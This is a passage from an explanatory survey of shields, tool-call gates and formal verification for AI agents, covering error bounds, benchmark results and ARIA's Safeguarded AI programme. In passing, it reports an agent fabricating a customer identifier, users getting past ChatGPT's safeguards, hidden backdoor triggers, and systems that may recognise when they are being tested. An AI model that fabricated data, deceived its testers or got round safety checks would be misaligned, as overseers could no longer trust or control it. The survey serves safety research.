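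A pre-shield masks forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces a forbidden action with a fallback. The two give the same result for Policy 2, but not in general. Suppose a policy gives two allowed actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a forbidden one 0.2. A pre-shield rescales the allowed actions to 0.625 and 0.375, while a post-shield that uses the second action as its fallback gives them 0.5 each.

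With δ = 0, the shield guarantees that an agent starting in a state from which it can avoid all risk will stay in such states, whichever permitted actions it takes. If no action meets the threshold, TempestPy allows the least risky ones, and the guarantee no longer holds.

With δ above 0 the shield is probabilistic, and its guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the threshold applies to each action separately and the risk is calculated as if the agent behaved perfectly afterwards. In the repeating file model, where D leads back to W, deleting at once has a risk of exactly 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.1 allows it for every batch. An agent that always deletes at once loses data within ten batches with probability 0.65, and eventually with probability 1. A limit on the total risk would have to account for the risks the agent has already run and those it would have run on other branches, as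 the two-branch example from Heck and colleagues showed.

Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two small grid worlds. In the first, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava, with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents learned quickly and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually scored reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an absolute shield let the agent avoid a pursuer that the unshielded agent never learned to escape. The tool lists every state explicitly, so it works only for small models, and someone still has to supply the model.

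For a language-model agent, the usual equivalent is a gate on tool calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that a deterministic gate can enforce a satisfiable safety rule exactly when it remembers enough of the history so far to tell whether the rule has been broken. This assumes that the gate has correct information about the relevant facts, such as whether a backup exists.

### Does blocking stop agents from finishing?

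An agent that can only delete immediately will get nothing done behind our gate. A study by Dantas and colleagues seems to show this on a large scale. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes, and take it as evidence that checking individual actions isn't enough.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with and without a verifier that could reject an action and explain why. A success counts as "safe" if the agent broke no rules along the way.

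| Model and domain | All successes, no verifier | All successes, verifier | Safe successes, no verifier | Safe successes, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already 2.6% or less without the verifier and never fell with it, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. Dantas and colleagues summarise the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), which these numbers don't support. However, they give the claim their lowest grade of certainty because it rests on one unreplicated study.

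The 94% comes from one model in one domain and is measured over individual proposed actions, but a single missed violation makes a whole task unsafe. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt, so it could not guarantee anything. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's violations in the shop involved made-up identifiers. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. Sah and colleagues suggest a deterministic check that every identifier appeared in an earlier tool result, which a gate can enforce.

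In the study, the designs with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent. The agents also recovered poorly from rejections, though they weren't good at the tasks anyway. Runs with a rejection but no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or errors.

Several studies report that deterministic checks leave task completion unchanged or improve it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) found that such checks could enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks, mostly through simple tests of a tool call's arguments. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The checks removed a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that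 a clear refusal prompts the agent to try something else when it would otherwise have finished with a wrong result. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate raised task success by blocking data changes that would have made the task impossible to complete.

We can also help the agent find a permitted action. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), checks the rules while the language model writes a tool call, and backtracks to generate a compliant one. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised the share of tasks GPT-5 completed within the rules from 66.1% to 70.6%.

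*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a plan verified in advance. The verifier checks that the plan obeys the rules and always has a next step until it reaches an end state, which may be a safe refusal. If the gate blocks the agent for straying from the plan, the agent can look up the remaining steps. On 207 tasks with four language models, no run broke a rule, and average task success was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives.

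The perfect compliance is unsurprising, because a gate that blocks every violation of a rule guarantees compliance with that rule. The gains in task success are more informative, but they come from tests that the systems' own developers ran, largely on customer-service tasks with written policies. In such tasks the correct outcome is usually the one the policy allows, so guiding an agent towards the rules also helps it reach the right answer. An agent with a command line and an open-ended task has no such policy to follow, so we can infer little from these results about how much blocking would reduce its task success.

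We also can't use logs of an agent running without a gate to estimate how many jobs it would fail to finish with one, because, as Ray points out, blocking an action changes what the agent does next. Suppose two file agents always delete files immediately when there is no gate, so their logs look alike. With a gate that requires a backup before deletion, one agent responds to a refusal by making the backup and finishes every job, while the other repeats its request and finishes none.

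## Does a verdict about the model hold for the deployed agent?

A proof carries over to a deployed agent only if the model describes the agent's real environment, the agent runs the policy we checked, and the formula expresses what people wanted. In practice, each condition is usually met only imperfectly.

### Slightly wrong probabilities

Suppose that in every state, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one in total variation. This means that the two distributions assign any set of next states probabilities that differ by at most ε. For example, if the model's success rate for backups is 0.8 and the true rate is 0.799, the distributions are 0.001 apart.

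To see how such errors add up, imagine the model and the real system running side by side from the same state. While they agree, we can link their random draws so that they move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. They are therefore still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An event that depends only on those H steps can turn out differently only if the two have separated, so its probability in the model differs from its real probability by at most

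1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ

| Steps (H) | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.010 |

If we prove that the model's risk is at most 1% over 100 steps and ε is 0.001, the deployed agent's risk could be as high as 10.5%. *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves the bound in a more general form and shows that no smaller bound is correct for all systems.

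An error of this size is hard to notice. Suppose someone sees a single log of 100 steps, equally likely to have come from the model or the real system, and has to guess which. By another of Bian and Abate's theorems, even the best guesser is right at most 54.8% of the time. Measuring ε directly is also hard, because by Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million trials, and a model may contain thousands of probabilities.

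For tasks that end, the bound is too pessimistic. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) counts the error at a step only if the run is still undecided, so the total error is at most ε times the average number of steps a run takes. Policy 2 takes about 2.23 steps on average to finish or lose data, so with ε = 0.001 its real risk is at most 0.00125 + 0.00223 ≈ 0.0035, however large H is. This new bound is still almost three times the risk in the model. For systems that keep running, *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that bounds like these quickly approach 1 as time passes, although the true difference is usually much smaller.

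Models that merge states need extra care because small differences between states can add up. Suppose a disk has 1,001 levels of wear, and the chance that a deletion destroys data rises by 0.001 per level, from 0 to 1. Neighbouring levels behave almost identically, so a loose definition of "close" may let us merge all the levels into one state. The model then gives the same result for an agent that starts where deletion is safe and one that starts where deletion is certain to destroy data. Bian and Abate show that under one definition in the literature, the error can reach 1 within two steps, however small the tolerance ε is. Their own definition avoids this by comparing states directly instead of through a chain of neighbours.

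### Missing transitions

CTL verdicts depend only on which arrows exist, so they stay the same if backups work 10% of the time instead of 80%. But a one-in-a-billion chance that a deletion also destroys the backup would add an arrow from B to L. Under Policy 1, AG ¬L and AG EF D would both change from true to false. The risk of data loss would rise only from 0 to one in a billion, so P≤0.01(F L) would remain true.

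As we saw with may transitions, extra arrows can't make AG ¬L seem true when it is false, so a cautious modeller can add an arrow wherever there is doubt. But if we add one for every conceivable accident, AG ¬L will be false for almost any physical system, and we will need probabilities again.

An arrow missing from the model can represent a likely step. If the backups are on the same disk as the files, wiping the disk always destroys both, so the step from B to L has probability 1. The model's distribution in B is then completely wrong, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. Attackers make this worse because they look for whatever the modeller left out.

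In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) also suggest monitoring the running system for observations that contradict the model and switching to a trusted backup controller if any appear. They also suggest deploying an agent for a limited time and verifying it again before extending its use. Monitoring helps if the first contradictory observation is harmless, such as an unfamiliar error message. It can't prevent the loss if an arrow missing from the model leads straight to L, because the first contradictory observation is then the loss itself.

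Delgrange proposes to keep comparing a learned model with the environment during training. If traffic in the warehouse changes and the margin of safety shrinks, the verifier would reject risky changes to the policy and send the robot to collect more data. A route with too little data would count as uncertified, even if the model predicted it was safe.

### A different policy from the one we checked

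Changing a single setting can turn a verified policy into a different one. Policy 2 deletes without a backup with probability 0.01 at temperature 1. Using the softmax formula, we can calculate what the same network does at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Chance of deleting in W | Risk of data loss | EF L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.000013 | true |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00125 | true |
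| 2 | 0.091 | 0.011 | true |

P≤0.01(F L) is true at temperature 1 but false at temperature 2. A proof of AG ¬L at temperature 0 doesn't hold at any higher temperature.

A less obvious problem is that fixing the random seed changes the risk of data loss. Suppose we reset the seed to the same value before every query, so that Policy 2 always makes the same choice in W. With 99% of seeds it always backs up and never loses data, and with the other 1% it deletes at once and has a 0.1 risk of losing it. The average risk over all seeds is 0.001, compared with 0.00125 for an agent that samples freely, because an agent with a fixed seed doesn't draw a new action after a failed backup.

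Memory can make the difference much larger. Suppose we check the agent by describing state W to it in a fresh conversation, and it deletes 1% of the time. In deployment it keeps the conversation, and after it has seen a backup fail, it deletes 50% of the time. The risk is now 0.001 + 0.198 × 0.056 ≈ 0.012, almost ten times what we calculated. To calculate the risk correctly, we would have to query the agent with the histories it will have in deployment.

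Updating the weights creates a new policy. If the update changes each state's action probabilities by at most ε in total variation, the next-state distributions also change by at most ε, so the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ applies again. But a developer who has tested the new model on a sample of prompts doesn't know the largest change over all states. If the policy is greedy, a tiny change in two nearly equal logits can change which action it chooses. Delgrange therefore considers training first and verifying afterwards brittle when goals and environments keep changing.

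### A formula that means something else

Dantas and colleagues take their figure of 24.8% to 34.2% correct translations from *Planetarium*, a benchmark by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). It contains 145,918 planning problems, each described in ordinary English, from three simple domains such as stacking blocks. The rules for the actions are fixed, and a language model must write the starting state and the goal in a formal planning language. A program then checks whether the result describes the same problem as the reference solution, even if it is written differently. For example, if the request is to build a tower three blocks high, the program accepts any three blocks.

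The lower figure is for GPT-4o without special training:

| Test | Share of GPT-4o's translations |
|---|---|
| correct syntax | 96.1% |
| a planner can solve the problem | 94.4% |
| same meaning as the reference | 24.8% |

The upper figure, 34.2%, is for the best model given extra training on the task. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The gap between the last two rows matters more. Roughly 70% of the translations described a solvable problem that wasn't the one in the text, so a planner would have returned a correct plan for the wrong task. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance. They report that interactive tools, which ask the user about ambiguous wording, reduce such errors, but that no study has brought the error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

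A formula can also hold trivially, as Wayne's rule about leaving the "Retry" state does if no worker can reach that state. Suppose a company wants the agent to report failed backups, and an engineer writes

AG(failed → AF reported)

In our model the formula is true even of an agent that never reports anything. A failed backup returns the agent to W, so no state has the label "failed". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, and in this case we say the formula holds vacuously.

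We can find the problem by checking EF failed, which is false in the model even though real backups can fail. We can also replace the part of the original formula about reporting with "false" and check again. The result, AG(failed → false), is also true, so that part had no effect on the verdict. Once we add a state for a failed backup, the original formula becomes false for the silent agent.

The same kind of check can reveal a missing arrow. If the modeller forgets the arrow from B to D and leaves the agent stuck in B, Policy 1 still satisfies AG ¬L, and only the failure of EF D reveals the mistake. Lamport recommended using possibility this way. However, people will only check for events they expect, and they might not have considered that a deletion could destroy the backup.

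Reachability checks also miss most mistranslations. In the benchmark, checking whether the goal could be reached would have rejected at most 5.6% of GPT-4o's answers, though 75.2% were wrong. A better method for those errors is to have an AI system look for cases where two candidate specifications differ, an approach Dalrymple and colleagues mention. For example, the two formulas we saw for "never delete before there is a backup" disagree about a run on which every backup fails. An engineer could show the user that run and ask whether it breaks the rule, which the user can answer without knowing any CTL.

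### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide quantitative guarantees for AI systems above some level of risk. Such a guarantee has three components: a model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the model. The proof may be absolute or may give an upper limit on the probability of harm. They suggest PCTL as one of the languages for the specification.

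They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find, and a deceptive system might recognise when someone is testing it. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since helped cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

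The bridge example supports modelling more than proof. Nobody has proved that a particular bridge will stand. Engineers learned to predict loads and materials well, and they add safety margins because their models are imperfect.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, much as selling drugs without them is. He describes an automated method that takes a neural network trained to add numbers, extracts its algorithm as Python code, and proves that the code adds all numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The property proved also has an exact definition, unlike "does no harm".

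### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for randomised software testing, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he thinks many papers claim too much for it. One of his objections is that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers simplifies the problem, he adds, but the conclusions then no longer apply to the program that runs.

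This is a good argument against analysing a whole network's weights, but much of the guaranteed-safe programme doesn't require that. As with the plans and certificates we saw earlier, a small program can check a network's output, however large the network is.

His objection to world models is harder to answer. He says that proving safety relative to a model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining the threats directly. His example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to supply a proof that their products are safe for humans. He thinks such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

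Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. It is much easier to prove that a synthesiser can't make certain known pathogens, which they list among their near-term goals. This requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but no model of the human body. The difficulty depends largely on whether the specification concerns what the machine does or what happens afterwards.

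Software has the same problem when it interacts with systems outside the model. We may be able to prove that an agent never sends a forbidden command, but to prove that none of its ordinary requests triggers an unknown bug in someone else's server, we would need a model of that server that includes the bug.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They suggest modelling people nondeterministically, since we can't predict human behaviour accurately. The proof then covers every behaviour in some set. This is sound, but it can be very restrictive. If the set includes pedestrians who jump in front of cars without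 warning, hardly any moving car is provably safe. If we leave them out, the model is missing a transition that can happen in the real world.

Their second reply is that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate enough models of the world are possible. This is less convincing, because an agent carrying out a plan needs to predict the consequences of one course of action well enough to succeed, while proving safety requires ruling out harm on every path. That includes harm the agent causes by accident, such as deleting a company's database without having any model of the company.

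They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is probably their best argument. A tester assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but may never write that down. A regulator can read a world model and ask why it has no arrow from "backed up" to "lost". But a long list of assumptions is useful only if people have the time and knowledge to examine it.

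Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software could replace general AI. He expects machine learning to outperform hand-written software at many tasks, and he points out that people can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into the largest test of these ideas described here. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan to build a "gatekeeper". AI systems would help experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world, search for proofs of safety in that model, and train a controller that was easy to verify. The programme would demonstrate this in a setting such as an electricity grid or a supply chain, to help persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

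ARIA has since changed the plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects continue. According to the programme's web page, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in a new version of the plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now puts cybersecurity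 first and ends in late 2027.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team would get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as one of the quarterly deadlines.

ARIA's stated reasons for its change of plan are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not a failed attempt to model the physical world. Energy, transport and medical devices remain among its later goals. The change looks like a concession to the critics, because models can match real systems most closely in software, but it is weak evidence about whether physical guarantees are possible.

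There is better evidence that verified software can work. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. Proofs for such software used to require a lot of expert labour, and she expects AI to greatly reduce that labour.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make their assumptions more accurate. Ammann writes that as proof becomes easier, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. She also raises the problem of showing an outsider that a proof applies to the system in use. ARIA requires the funded teams to state their assumptions and the attacks they have considered, and a separate red team will try to break each verified system. If an attack succeeds against software whose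 proof is correct, it probably exploited something the model left out.
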